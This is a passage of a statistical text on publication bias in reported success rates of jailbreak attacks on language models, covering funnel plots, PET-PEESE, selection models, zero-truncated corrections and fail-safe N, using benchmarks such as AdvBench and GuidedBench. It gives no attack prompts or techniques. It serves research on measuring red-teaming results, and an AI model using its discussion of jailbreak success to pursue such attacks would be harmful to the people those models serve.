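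The standard corrections come from fields such as psychology, where the standard error in a small experiment is often as large as the real differences between effects. In that case, about half of the amount by which a striking result exceeds the average is luck. Attack research is different because an attacker can run hundreds of prompts cheaply, so the standard error is small and the correction changes the result little.

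### Attacks that nobody wrote up

Close agreement between published and rebuilt rates is good evidence that luck isn't the main distortion in papers like these 30, but it provides no evidence about the attacks that people tried and never published.

Suppose researchers develop 100 attacks, with true success rates that average 60% and have a standard deviation of 15 points. They measure each one precisely and publish those that succeed at least 80% of the time. About nine attacks become public, with an average success rate of roughly 86%. All of them replicate, so correcting for luck leaves the published average unchanged, even though the average over all 100 attacks is 60%.

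The nine published attacks still include the strongest one, but their average overestimates a typical attack's success rate by 26 points, and replicating them a hundred times would not change this.

Replications can sometimes help estimate reporting probabilities, but only if luck influenced which results were published. When researchers choose what to publish by an attack's true strength, the original and repeat results agree, so comparing them gives no information about the 91 missing attacks. An analyst then needs either a record of those attacks or an assumption about how they differ from the published ones.

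## Funnel plots and corrections based on study size

In medicine, the most common such assumption is that the missing results come mainly from small studies. A large trial is expensive and widely known, so researchers will probably publish whatever it finds, but they can quietly drop a small one. Small studies also vary more by chance, so if only the impressive ones are published, they will show larger effects than the large studies. Several methods use this difference to detect missing results and correct for them.

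### The funnel plot

A *funnel plot* shows each study as a point. The horizontal position shows the effect and the vertical position shows the standard error, on a reversed scale that puts the most precise studies at the top. If every study measures the same effect and nobody withholds results, the points form an upside-down funnel, wide at the bottom and narrow at the top. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one of the bottom corners is empty.

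Sterne, Sutton and colleagues (2011), in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*, use trials of intravenous magnesium after a heart attack as an extreme example. Small trials suggested that magnesium saved lives, but a very large trial, ISIS-4, then found no benefit. A fixed-effect analysis gives ISIS-4 90% of the weight and also finds no benefit, but in a random-effects analysis the small trials dominate and magnesium appears to work.

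The funnel plot for magnesium is clearly lopsided, but it doesn't show why. If authors had withheld every trial without a significant result, nearly all the published small trials should be significant, but many were not. Sterne and colleagues think poor methods in the small trials, or later improvements in standard care, could also explain the pattern. Statisticians therefore use the neutral term *small-study effect* for any tendency of less precise studies to report larger effects. A funnel plot can also be symmetrical even though results are missing.

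People are also bad at judging these plots by eye. Simmonds (2015), in *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots*, simulated meta-analyses with nothing missing to see how lopsided their plots look by chance. With ten studies, the five least precise must all fall on the same side before the imbalance is unusual enough to count as evidence.

### Testing for asymmetry and correcting it

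*Egger's test*, which comes from *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test* (1997), replaces the eye with a regression. It fits a straight line through the points,

effect = b₀ + b₁ × SE,

where SE is the standard error and each study has a weight of 1/SE². The test asks whether the slope b₁ differs from zero by more than chance would explain. A positive slope means that less precise studies report larger effects.

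The test often misses real bias. Sterne and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than ten studies, and in Simmonds's simulations it needed either extreme publication bias or more than about 50 studies to detect bias even half the time. A significant slope is also ambiguous. Stuck, Rubenstein and Wieland (1998) objected in a reply that asymmetry in a funnel plot was probably due to true heterogeneity.

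*Trim-and-fill* goes further and estimates what is missing. Zwetsloot, Van Der Naald and colleagues (2017) describe the steps in *Standardized mean differences cause funnel plot distortion in publication bias assessments*. The analyst mirrors the plot around the pooled effect, temporarily removes studies that have no counterpart on the other side, and recalculates the pooled effect from the rest. The analyst then puts the removed studies back and adds an invented study for each, with the same precision, mirrored around the new pooled effect. After repeating this until the plot is symmetrical, the analyst pools the real and invented studies.

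*PET*, the precision-effect test, uses the same line as Egger's test but takes the intercept b₀, instead of the slope, as the corrected effect. The intercept is the effect the line predicts for a study with a standard error of zero, which would be an infinitely large study.

A simple case shows why a straight line makes sense. Suppose a treatment does nothing and journals publish only significant results in its favour, meaning estimates more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. The average published estimate is then 2.34 standard errors, whatever the size of the study, so published results lie around a line through the origin and the intercept correctly gives an effect of zero.

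If the treatment does work, large studies nearly always find a significant effect, so the filter hardly affects them. The bias grows slowly at first as the standard error rises from zero. *PEESE*, the precision-effect estimate with standard errors, allows for this by replacing SE with SE² in the regression. Analysts usually run PET first and switch to PEESE if PET's intercept differs significantly from zero, a procedure known as PET-PEESE.

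All these methods assume that, without selective reporting, a study's effect and its precision would be unrelated. Asymmetry indicates missing results only if this assumption holds.

### A rate largely determines its own standard error

Funnel plots assume that, without selective disclosure, a study's result is unrelated to its standard error. Attack success rates violate this assumption because the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), depends on the proportion itself. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points for an attack that succeeds 50% of the time and 1.4 for one that succeeds 98% of the time, so the higher rate looks more precise even though both tests are the same size.

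Analysts often convert proportions to the *logit* scale before pooling them. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and unlike a percentage it has no upper or lower limit. Its standard error is 1/√(np(1 − p)), or 0.20 for the 50% attack and 0.71 for the 98% attack, so the higher rate now looks far less precise.

Egger's test can therefore find asymmetry in either direction even when no results were withheld. Among tests of equal size with success rates above 50%, higher rates have larger standard errors on the logit scale, which is the pattern publication bias would produce. On the percentage scale, higher rates have smaller standard errors, which is the opposite pattern. Below 50%, both relationships reverse.

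*In meta-analyses of proportion studies* (Hunter, Saratzis and colleagues, 2014) demonstrated this problem by simulation. For very low proportions, funnel plots of log odds against 1/SE were asymmetric even without publication bias, but plots against study size were not. The paper reported a similar contrast in published death rates after surgery to repair the main artery in the abdomen. The result also applies to high proportions, because an attack success rate of 98% is a failure rate of 2%. Switching between the two changes the sign of the log odds but not their standard error, so the funnel plot becomes its mirror image.

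Zwetsloot and colleagues found the same kind of distortion in animal experiments, which often report the difference between two groups in units of the standard deviation. The variance of this standardized difference d is approximately

SE² = (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The second term grows with the effect. In simulated meta-analyses of 30 small studies with a true effect of one standard deviation and no missing results, Egger's test wrongly found asymmetry 67.2% of the time. It should have done so about 5% of the time, and with plain unstandardized differences it did so 4.6% of the time.

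The choice of scale can also make studies appear to be missing. When Zwetsloot and colleagues applied trim-and-fill to 785 real results on an unstandardized scale, it added no studies. After they standardized the same results, it added 196 and lowered the estimated effect from 2.8 to 1.9.

The link between effect and standard error is much weaker in these animal experiments than for success rates. With ten animals per group, the standard error rises from 0.45 to 0.55 as the standardized difference goes from zero to two. With 100 prompts, the standard error of a success rate falls by a factor of more than three as the rate rises from 50% to 98%.

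### Six reports worked by hand

Suppose testers run six tests of attacks on a model and publish all of them. At each of three test sizes, one attack succeeds 70% of the time and another 90% of the time. The average success rate is 80% at every size, so size and success rate are unrelated.

| Report | Prompts | Success rate | SE (points) | Weight (1/SE²) | SE (logit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70% | 6.48 | 0.024 | 0.31 |
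| B | 50 | 90% | 4.24 | 0.056 | 0.47 |
| C | 100 | 70% | 4.58 | 0.048 | 0.22 |
| D | 100 | 90% | 3.00 | 0.111 | 0.33 |
| E | 200 | 70% | 3.24 | 0.095 | 0.15 |
| F | 200 | 90% | 2.12 | 0.222 | 0.24 |

PET on the percentage scale starts with two weighted averages. The average success rate comes to 84.0%, already above 80% because the 90% reports have more weight, and the average standard error is 3.10 points. With w for a report's weight, the slope is

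b₁ = Σ w(SE − 3.10)(rate − 84.0) / Σ w(SE − 3.10)² = −3.29 / 0.665 ≈ −4.95,

and the intercept is

b₀ = 84.0 + 4.95 × 3.10 ≈ 99.3.

PET therefore gives a corrected success rate of 99.3%, which is too high. With a fixed number of prompts, the standard error reaches zero only at 0% or 100%, so extending the line to a standard error of zero pushes the estimate towards whichever of the two is nearer. PEESE gives 90.4%, which is lower but still too high.

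On the logit scale, the weighted average is 1.25, the average standard error is 0.225 and the slope is 4.59. The intercept is 1.25 − 4.59 × 0.225 ≈ 0.22, which converts back to a success rate of 55%. PEESE gives 69%. PET therefore corrects the same six reports to 99% or 55% depending on the scale, although the correct rate is 80% and no correction was needed.

With only six reports, neither slope is statistically significant, so a careful analyst would not trust these results. More data would not help, because with sixty reports in the same pattern, Egger's test would find highly significant asymmetry in opposite directions on the two scales, and the PET estimates would stay the same.

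The usual rule for choosing between PET and PEESE also makes little sense here. The choice depends on a test of whether the effect is zero, which in a drug trial means that the drug does nothing. But a logit of zero is a success rate of 50%, which has no special meaning for an attack.

### Using sample size instead

One remedy is to measure precision by the number of prompts, which doesn't depend on the success rate. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend replacing the standard error with 1/√n. In simulations of 300 small studies with none missing, this cut the false-positive rate of Egger's test from 100% to 4.3%. The test still detected simulated publication bias 72.4% of the time. They also reanalysed five published reviews that had reported asymmetry. The asymmetry disappeared in three, and trim-and-fill no longer added studies to any of them, although it had previously added 252 to the largest.

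Another option is to transform the rate to the arcsine of √p, which has a standard error of about 1/(2√n) whatever the rate is, so a test on this scale also depends only on sample size. For trials with yes-or-no outcomes, Sterne and colleagues consider an arcsine test the only one shown to work reasonably well when real differences between studies are large, which they define as a variance above 0.1 in the log odds ratio. Around a success rate of 80%, a variance of 0.1 in the logit corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt differ by far more than that.

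In the six-report example, a regression on 1/√n gives a flat line at 80%, provided that the weights also depend on n rather than on the standard error. If the tester withholds report A, the only remaining 50-prompt result is 90%. The line then slopes in the expected direction, but with weights proportional to n, the correction overshoots to 72%, as can easily happen with so few reports.

If the testers withhold all three 70% results, the public sees 90% at every size, so the line is flat again and the corrected rate is 90%. Sample size solves the problem of false alarms, but no method based on study size can detect selection that affects large and small tests equally. Selection by an attack's true strength has this effect, because a weak attack is no more likely to be published after 500 prompts than after 50.

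### When most tests have the same size

Sterne and colleagues advise against testing for asymmetry when the studies all have similar standard errors, because there is then no funnel to examine. Many attack papers come close to this. In *GuidedBench* (2025), Huang, Wang and colleagues surveyed 37 jailbreak methods and the data used to test them. At least 23 used AdvBench or part of it, and at least seven of those used a subset of 50 prompts. Huang and colleagues suspect that authors copy earlier papers' choices to make comparison easier. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) likewise uses 50 AdvBench requests for most experiments and all 520 for one. A funnel plot of such papers would consist mostly of two rows of points, one for tests with 50 prompts and one for tests with 520.

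Nguyen and colleagues published all 81 success rates from their main study, each based on 50 requests. On the percentage scale, all 81 points must lie on a single arch, with a standard error of 7.1 percentage points at a 50% success rate and zero at both ends. This shape comes entirely from the standard error formula, so it can't show whether results are missing.

Of those 81 rates, 17 are exactly 0% and four are exactly 100%. These 21 rates have a calculated standard error of zero on the percentage scale and no finite value on the logit scale. Analysts often add half a success and half a failure to the counts to avoid this problem. With that correction, the logit standard error is 1.48 for a perfect score on five prompts and 1.41 for a perfect score on 520. The two tests look almost equally precise, although one is 104 times as large. The two models on which Lee and colleagues succeeded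 in 36 of 36 dialogues would each have a standard error of 1.42.

When test sizes vary, the reasons may be related to the success rate. *JailBound* (2026) tested two variants of its method on prompts from several benchmarks, always against the same model. The variants averaged 66.9% on prompts from AdvBench and 30.5% on prompts from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 requests. If one team ran the method on all of AdvBench and another on all of JailbreakBench, the smaller test would probably show the lower rate even if neither team withheld any results.

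GuidedBench could produce the opposite pattern. It has 200 questions and gives credit only for specific harmful details. Reported success rates for some attacks exceeded 90% on earlier benchmarks, but the best average in GuidedBench's main results was about 30%. An analyst who plotted these results alongside older ones from 50 prompts would see higher rates in the smaller tests. PET on sample size would correct for the gap as if missing reports had caused it, although much of it comes from differences in the questions and scoring.

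Cost also affects test size. Huang and colleagues chose 200 questions partly because attacks that refine a prompt over many rounds are expensive to run. If expensive attacks are also stronger, small tests will tend to show higher rates. Weak targets could have the same effect. A hobbyist may post a jailbreak after five successes on a poorly defended model, while a developer may need thousands of attempts to find any failure in a well-defended one. But quick trials of inexpensive, weak attacks would make small tests show lower rates. In each case, the intercept mostly describes the attacks and models that get the largest tests, which may be far from the average the analyst wanted.

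### When reporters influence the precision

The distortion described so far comes from arithmetic, but researchers can also influence their standard errors through how they analyse their data. In *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research*, Irsova, Bom and colleagues (2025) call precision *spurious* if it exceeds what a correctly specified analysis would give. For example, pupils with the same teacher are not independent observations, so a study that ignores this will usually report too small a standard error.

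Spurious precision does the most damage when it depends on the result. Suppose a researcher gets a small, insignificant effect and makes it significant by choosing an analysis with a smaller standard error. The estimate hasn't changed, so a simple average over studies remains unbiased. But the large estimates keep their large standard errors while some small estimates now have small ones, so the funnel plot is lopsided. Weighting by precision then biases the average, and PET-PEESE increases the bias by extrapolating towards the studies that look most precise.

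Irsova and colleagues tested seven common estimators in simulations, including two selection models, and none did well with even modest spurious precision of this kind. In some cases an unweighted average was more accurate than the correction methods.

Attack reports can easily look more precise than they are. A tester who draws ten responses to each of 50 prompts can report 500 trials, which shrinks the calculated standard error by a factor of about three. If the same prompts succeed every time, the 500 trials contain little more information than 50. Lee and colleagues' 108 dialogues have a milder version of this problem, since counting scenario-model pairs instead raised the standard error from 2.2 to 3.4 points. Few papers give an alternative figure. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 papers on language model safety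 and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse their success rates more deeply. An analyst usually has to calculate the standard error from the rate and the stated number of trials.

Irsova and colleagues propose a correction called MAIVE, the Meta-Analysis Instrumental Variable Estimator. The analyst regresses the reported squared standard errors on 1/n and replaces them with the predicted values in PET-PEESE, which keeps only the part of the precision that sample size explains. In the six-report example, the predicted squared standard errors are exactly 1,500/n, and the standard version of MAIVE, which drops the precision weights, gives 80%.

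MAIVE needs a reasonably large set of estimates, a strong relation between sample size and reported precision, and sample sizes that researchers did not choose with the result in mind. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) uses it for school data, where many studies took their sample sizes from existing records. *Optimal Inflation Rate* (2026) rejects MAIVE because the economic models it studies have no suitable sample sizes.

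Benchmark papers satisfy the last of these conditions fairly well because the benchmark usually fixes the number of prompts, but this also leaves little variation in size. Informal reports vary much more in size, but the reporter decides when to stop testing. Someone who posts a jailbreak after five successes in a row, but would have kept testing after a failure, produces small tests with perfect scores even if every test eventually becomes public. The stated number of trials may also include repeated responses to the same prompt, so an analyst using sample size should count distinct prompts if the report gives that number.

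## Selection models and what they can identify

Funnel-plot methods detect missing results from the relation between effect size and study size. A *selection model* instead describes the reporting decision, and jointly estimates the reporting probability and the true effects. *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* (McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen, 2016) divides such a model into a data model, which describes the results researchers would obtain, published or not, and a selection part, which gives the chance that each result becomes public.

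Let f(x) be the share of all results that equal x (or the density, if results lie on a continuous scale), and let r(x) be the reporting probability. The share of public results that equal x is then

g(x) = r(x) f(x) / R,

where R is the average reporting probability over all results. Dividing by R makes the shares add up to 100%. In the earlier example, where 20% of attempts succeeded and attackers reported 66% of successes and 22% of failures, R is 0.308 and the formula gives the same public success rate as before, 43%.

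Halving both reporting rates would halve R too and leave the 43% unchanged. As Andrews and Kasy (2017) point out in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, public results can therefore identify r(x) only up to a constant factor. Here, the most we could learn from them is that attackers are three times as likely to report a success as a failure. We could then correct the success rate by dividing the public odds of success by three to get the true odds, but we couldn't work out how many attempts stayed private.

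Even the factor of three requires assumptions. The public sees only g, and many combinations of f and r produce the same g, including full reporting with f equal to g. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. Selection models differ mainly in what they assume to identify r.

### Steps at the significance threshold

The best-known model comes from Hedges (1992), in *Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis*. It assumes that r depends only on a study's *p-value*, the chance of a result at least as strong if the true effect were zero. It also assumes that r is a step function, which is constant within each range of p-values but can differ between ranges. Moss (2019), in *Infinite Diameter Confidence Sets in Hedges' Publication Bias Model*, describes an editor who looks only at the p-value and might publish every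 study with a value below 0.025, 60% of those between 0.025 and 0.05, and 10% of the rest.

The analyst chooses where the steps are, then estimates their heights and the average and spread of the true effects. The true effects are assumed to be normally distributed. Vevea and Hedges (1995), in *A General Linear Model for Estimating Effect Size in the Presence of Publication Bias*, let the average effect depend on features of each study. For attacks, these could be the target model or the type of attack.

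Selection models depend heavily on the assumption that true effects are normally distributed. If measurement error is also normal, the results follow a smooth curve, so a sudden drop on the nonsignificant side of the threshold must come from selection, and the size of the drop gives the ratio of the reporting probabilities. This works well when the assumptions hold. In *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, Schimmack (2026) simulated studies that all had the same effect and deleted half of the nonsignificant results. The model estimated that 54% of the nonsignificant results remained, and it recovered the average effect accurately.

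In another simulation, Schimmack drew the true effects from a skewed distribution with an average of zero. A study's probability of being reported rose gradually with its chance of reaching significance, instead of jumping at the significance threshold. Half of the nonsignificant results were again missing, but the model estimated that nonsignificant results were 1.2 times as likely to be published as significant ones. The correction raised the estimated average effect from 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations, further from the true value of zero. In a much larger set of simulations, the model's confidence intervals contained the true amount of bias only about half the time. Schimmack helped develop a competing method, but anyone can rerun the simulations.

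Hedges and Vevea (1996), in *Estimating Effect Size Under Publication Bias*, found that the corrected average was usually much less biased than the uncorrected one, even when the model assumed the wrong distribution of true effects. However, their test for selection gave false alarms up to ten times as often as it should. The correction also made estimates more variable, so it reduced the overall error only when selection was substantial.

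When the steps are fixed in advance, the model's parameters are identified, but Moss proves that any method that guarantees valid confidence intervals for the average effect must sometimes produce an infinitely long one. Published results come largely from the upper tail of the distribution. A normal distribution with an implausibly low average and a large enough spread can have almost the same upper tail as one with a less extreme average, so a finite set of published results may not rule out the implausible values.

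The *Copas model*, named after the statistician John Copas, lets a study's estimate and its standard error affect reporting separately. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (2025) describes its central device, a hidden variable that decides whether each study becomes public. In the usual version this is a score,

a + b/SE + δ,

and the study appears if the score is above zero. With b positive, precise studies are more likely to appear. The random term δ may be correlated with the study's sampling error, and a positive correlation means that lucky results are more likely to appear. The public results usually contain too little information to estimate a and b well, so analysts try a range of values. For attack success rates, the model also has the same difficulty as a funnel plot, because the standard error depends on the rate.

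*Robust Bayesian meta-analysis* (RoBMA) fits several step-function and regression models instead of choosing one, then averages their estimates, giving more weight to models that predict the data better. Schimmack tried it on simulated studies of equal size and found that the step-function models received most of the weight, since the standard errors varied very little and regression on them was therefore uninformative. The same would probably happen with a set of attack papers that all use 50 prompts. Averaging also can't correct an error that all the models share.

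### Identification from repeated tests

Andrews and Kasy show that an analyst can sometimes recover r without assuming its shape. One way is to repeat every published study with the same protocol on a new sample. If there were no selection, the original and the repeat would be interchangeable, so a result of a followed by b would be as common as b followed by a. If only the original has to pass a filter, then

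(share of pairs with b first and a second) / (share with a first and b second) = r(b) / r(a).

For example, if 1,000 single attempts with a 20% success rate are each repeated once, about 160 succeed and then fail, and another 160 fail and then succeed. If attackers report 66% of first-round successes and 22% of first-round failures, the public sees about 106 pairs that succeed first and 35 that fail first, a ratio of three. Dividing the public odds of success by three corrects the public success rate from 43% to 20%. The attempts don't need to have equal chances of success, because the two orders are equally likely for each attempt.

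Andrews and Kasy used large replication projects in psychology and experimental economics to estimate that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Such projects repeat studies systematically and report every repeat. The closest equivalent in attack research is the set of 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt, but they revised a rebuild only if it fell well short of the published rate, so the repeats were also subject to selection. The method also needs some published failures. If attackers post only successes, every public pair of an original result and its repeat starts with a success, and the repeats cover only the attacks that people posted.

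The reporting decision must also depend only on the original result. If it also depends on the true effect, an analyst can multiply the reporting probability by any function of the true effect, divide the distribution of true effects by the same function, and fit the public data equally well. Andrews and Kasy's correction for a single study still works in this case, but the average over all studies is no longer identified. The earlier example, in which researchers tested 100 attacks and published only the nine or so with high true success rates, is an extreme case of reporting that depends on the true effect.

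Their other approach needs no new experiments. Without selection, the results of imprecise studies should have the same distribution as those of precise ones, with more noise. Any other difference between them can be used to estimate r. This requires that true effects be unrelated to standard errors, that reporting depend on the estimate divided by its standard error, and that standard errors vary over a continuous range. With this approach, Andrews and Kasy estimated that studies finding a significant negative effect of minimum wages on employment were about three times as likely to be published as studies with insignificant results. In research on deworming children, insignificant results seemed more likely to be published, but the estimate was too noisy to rule out no selection.

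Published attack success rates violate the first requirement because of how they are calculated. They also nearly violate the last one, because so many papers use either 50 or 520 prompts.

### What replaces p = 0.05

To use a step function, the analyst has to know where the steps are, and attack reports have no standard threshold. Testers seldom ask whether a success rate differs significantly from zero, because one real success shows that the rate is above zero. At least three other thresholds are plausible, but no published data seem to show how often reporters use each one.

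The lowest threshold is a single success. It suits hobbyists and red teams who want to show that an attack can work, and it makes r zero when every attempt fails and positive otherwise.

A result may instead need to beat the previous best to be published. If researchers test 100 equally strong attacks one after another and publish only those that set a new record, about five become public (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2). Each published score is higher than the last, so attacks seem to be improving even though all are equally strong. An analyst who knew the record at each date could use it as the threshold for the next report. But papers use different models, judges and prompts, and it is often unclear which record a researcher was trying to beat.

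A large number of perfect scores in a collection of reports is evidence of selection only if the analyst knows the test sizes and has some idea of the true success rates. Selection may inflate the number because a 100% success rate attracts attention, but strong attacks can also produce perfect scores without selection, especially in small tests. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time will succeed on all of five prompts in 59% of tests, and on all of 50 prompts in only 0.5%.

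All selection models also treat the reporting rule as fixed, while reporters who know how analysts correct their results may change it.

### Attackers who post only after a success

At the lowest threshold, attackers post their numbers of successes and attempts if they succeed at least once. Each attacker makes n independent attempts, each with a chance p of success. The share who post is the best-of-K rate with K = n, so R = 1 − (1 − p)^n. By the general formula, the chance that a post reports x successes is the ordinary binomial probability divided by R, for x = 1, 2, …, n. The number of successes in a post therefore follows a *zero-truncated binomial distribution*.

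Before the filter, attackers average np successes. Those with no successes add nothing to the total, so removing them leaves the total unchanged and divides the number of attackers by R. The average number of successes per post is np/R, and the expected reported rate is

p / (1 − (1 − p)^n).

If each attempt has a p = 5% chance of success and each attacker makes n = 10 attempts, the chance that an attacker has no successes is 0.95^10 ≈ 0.599. If only attackers with at least one success post, about 40% do, and their average success rate is 0.05 / 0.401 ≈ 12.5%. Out of 1,000 attackers, 401 post a combined 500 successes in 4,010 attempts, and the other 599 don't report their 5,990 failed attempts.

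The analyst now has to solve the formula for p. It has no simple solution, but the reported rate always rises with p, so trying a few values is enough. With ten attempts per attacker:

| True success rate | Attackers who post | Average rate in posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 15.4% |
| 20% | 89.3% | 22.4% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50.0% |

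The correction converts the average of 12.5% in the posts to the true rate of 5%. That 5% is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of p, the value that makes the posted counts most probable.

The correction works because the posts report different numbers of successes. Of the 401 posts, about 315 report one success, 75 report two and 11 report three or more. The ratio of twos to ones depends on p, so the analyst can estimate p from it and then use the binomial formula to estimate how many attackers had no successes. If half of the successful attackers never post, for reasons unrelated to how many successes they had, the estimate of p stays the same on average, but the estimated number of attackers who didn't post will be too low.

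The lost information makes the estimate less precise. If 100 attackers make ten attempts each and about 40 of the attackers post their results, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points with all 100 records.

Geneticists make the same correction when they study only families in which a trait has appeared, as *Fleece variation in alpaca (Vicugna pacos)* does for two types of coat. *Zero-Truncated Modelling in a Meta-Analysis on Suicide Data after Bariatric Surgery* (Dennett, Overstall and Böhning, 2023) provides a medical example. An earlier review had searched only for studies that recorded at least one suicide after weight-loss surgery, and found 27. Pooling them gives a rate of 44.5 suicides per 100,000 person-years. A zero-truncated count model gives a lower rate of 31.8, and an estimate of about 107 missing studies with no suicides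 (95% interval 74 to 237).

The model fitted the 27 studies well, but Dennett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether it also holds for the studies with no suicides. For attacks, there is good reason to doubt that it would. Suppose half the goals are impossible and attempts at the other half succeed 10% of the time, so the average is still 5%. All the posts then come from the possible goals and average 15.4%. The formula converts this to 10%, twice the true rate, even though the posts fit a binomial model perfectly.

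The answer also depends on what attackers do after they fail. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2025) compares scientists who run an experiment once and drop the idea if it fails with scientists who repeat it until it succeeds. The paper proves that the two habits can produce identical published data from different true effects.

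The same public record can fit different average success rates, depending on how attackers decide what to post. Suppose half the goals have a 2% success rate and half have 10%, for an average of 6%. If attackers make one batch of ten attempts at each goal and post the batch only if it contains a success, 78% of their posts will be about the easier goals. If they instead repeat batches of ten until one contains a success, and post only that batch, they will eventually post about every goal. These attackers would produce exactly the same public record if 78% of the goals were easy, for an average of 8.2%, so readers can't tell from the posts alone whether the true average is 6% or 8.2%.

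### Misstated attempts and posts without numbers

So far every post has given the true number of attempts. If attackers make ten attempts but say they made only three, their average of 1.25 successes per post looks like a rate of 41.5%. The analyst solves the formula with n = 3 and gets a corrected rate of about 21%, more than four times the true 5%.

This is hard to detect from the posts. About one in 400 would report more successes than attempts. Apart from that, a model with three attempts and a 21% success rate predicts that 401 posts will contain about 310 with one success, 84 with two and 8 with three. The actual figures would be about 315, 75 and 11, and a standard test of fit would miss a discrepancy of this size more often than not.

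If the posts give the number of successes but not the number of attempts, the analyst can still estimate the average number of successes per attacker, including attackers who never post. In the example, this average is about 0.5. But the analyst cannot identify p, because 10 attempts at a 5% success rate and 100 attempts at 0.5% both average 0.5 successes and lead to nearly the same posts.

Many posts give even less information and say only that a jailbreak works. Attackers post this message whenever they have at least one success, so the probability that a post contains it is

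R / R = 1

for every value of p above zero. In statistical terms, the likelihood doesn't depend on p. A thousand such posts are as compatible with a success rate of 0.1% as with one of 90%, and no selection model can recover the rate from them. The number of posts would be informative if the analyst knew how many people had tried and how often each of them had tried, but neither figure is public.

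### Selection that leaves no trace

An analyst may be unable to detect selection even in reports with complete and accurate numbers. In *When is p-hacking detectable?*, Faridani (2026) studies what the distribution of reported test statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) can reveal. *P-hacking* means trying several analyses and reporting the most favourable. If researchers report everything, each test statistic is the true effect divided by the standard error, plus normal noise. Faridani calls selective reporting *undetectable* if it changes the distribution of reported results but some other set of true effects, fully reported, would produce the same changed distribution.

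A sharp threshold for reporting is always detectable with enough data, because blurring would remove any jump from fully reported results. Faridani's test measures the distance between the reported distribution and the nearest one that full reporting could produce. It detected distortions in a collection of 641 economics articles, but none in a large set of medical trials.

Selection without a sharp threshold can be invisible. In Faridani's main example, an editor looks at a result and works out the probability that the true effect exceeds some value c. The editor then publishes the result with exactly that probability. By the general formula, the density of published results at x is proportional to

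P(true effect ≥ c, given x) × f(x),

and by Bayes' rule this equals the joint density of getting the result x and having a true effect above c. The published results therefore look exactly like a complete record from a field in which every true effect is above c. If the true effects follow a standard normal distribution and c is zero, the published results suggest that all effects are positive, though a third of them come from studies with negative true effects.

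The same argument applies to success rates. Consider a large collection of attacks, each tried once. Half are weak, with a 20% success rate, and half are strong, with an 80% success rate. An attack that succeeds has an 80% chance of being strong, and one that fails has a 20% chance. If attackers report each result with that probability, they report 80% of successes and 20% of failures, and the public record contains four successes for every failure. A complete record of tests on strong attacks alone would look the same. But the average success rate across the whole collection is 50%, and 32% of the reported attacks are weak.

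More generally, Faridani proves that selection is undetectable if the probability of reporting a result equals the expected value of some function of the true effect, given the result and anything else the reporter knows. This other knowledge can include information about the true effect, but it must be independent of the random error in the reported result. The proof also assumes that reporters have correct beliefs about how common strong and weak effects are, which is demanding for real people.

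Even so, this describes many attackers better than a significance threshold does, because they want to know whether an attack really works and judge that from more than the measured rate. They may have tried it a few more times in private, asked a friend to repeat it, or seen a similar method work on another model. They don't need to decide at random either. If each attacker reports an attack when they think its chance of being strong exceeds a personal cutoff, and these cutoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, then 80% of attackers will report an attack that they think has an 80% chance of being strong.

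Reporting only the highest of k independent runs of the same experiment can also be undetectable. Faridani shows that this is the case whenever the true effects include a normally distributed component with a variance of at least 1 − 1/k, in units of the squared standard error. For the best of 20 runs, this threshold is 0.95. In the earlier example of attacks with normally distributed true rates, the standard deviation was 15 percentage points and the standard error 4.9, which gives a variance of about 9 in these units, so the differences between attacks would be large enough to hide this kind of selection.

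Variation in precision doesn't solve the problem. Faridani shows that selection by an editor who considers both the estimate and its standard error can be undetectable, even if true effects and standard errors are unrelated. But repeating the tests can help. If the public record in the attack example were complete, all the reported attacks would be strong, and 80% of repeats would succeed. Because 32% of the reported attacks are weak, only 61% would. Comparing the number of reported successes that fail on repeat with the number of reported failures that succeed, as Andrews and Kasy propose, would also show that attackers report successes four times as often as failures. Dividing the odds of success in the public record by four gives the correct average of 50%.

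That calculation works only if the reporting decision depended on the public result alone. If every attacker also made one private attempt and took it into account in the same way, the public record would still show 80% successes. Successes followed by failures would be about 2.6 times as common as failures followed by successes, and the corrected rate would be 61% instead of 50%. To do better, the analyst would need the results of the private attempts.

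## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when the reporting rule is unknown

Selection models estimate the reporting probability from public results, which often contain too little information to do so. The analyst can instead leave the reporting rule unknown and either give the full range of true rates that fit the data or calculate how strong selection would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

### Fail-safe N

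Rosenthal tried the second of these in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. His *fail-safe N* is the number of hidden null studies that would make a significant combined result insignificant. Suppose k published studies have an average result of Z̄ standard errors above zero, and X hidden studies average exactly zero. The combined result is then kZ̄/√(k + X) standard errors above zero. Setting this equal to 1.645, the one-sided 5% threshold, gives

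X = k²Z̄²/2.706 − k.

The fail-safe N is flawed because it assumes that the hidden studies average zero. If journals publish the highest results, the rest must average less than the whole set. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, imagines 1,000 studies of an effect that doesn't exist, of which only the top 5% are published. Those 50 studies average 2.06 standard errors above zero, so the fail-safe N is about 3,900. A reviewer would conclude that only thousands of missing studies could threaten the finding, but leaving out 950 was enough to produce it. The hidden studies average −0.11 standard errors, and there are 19 for every published one, so together they cancel the published results.

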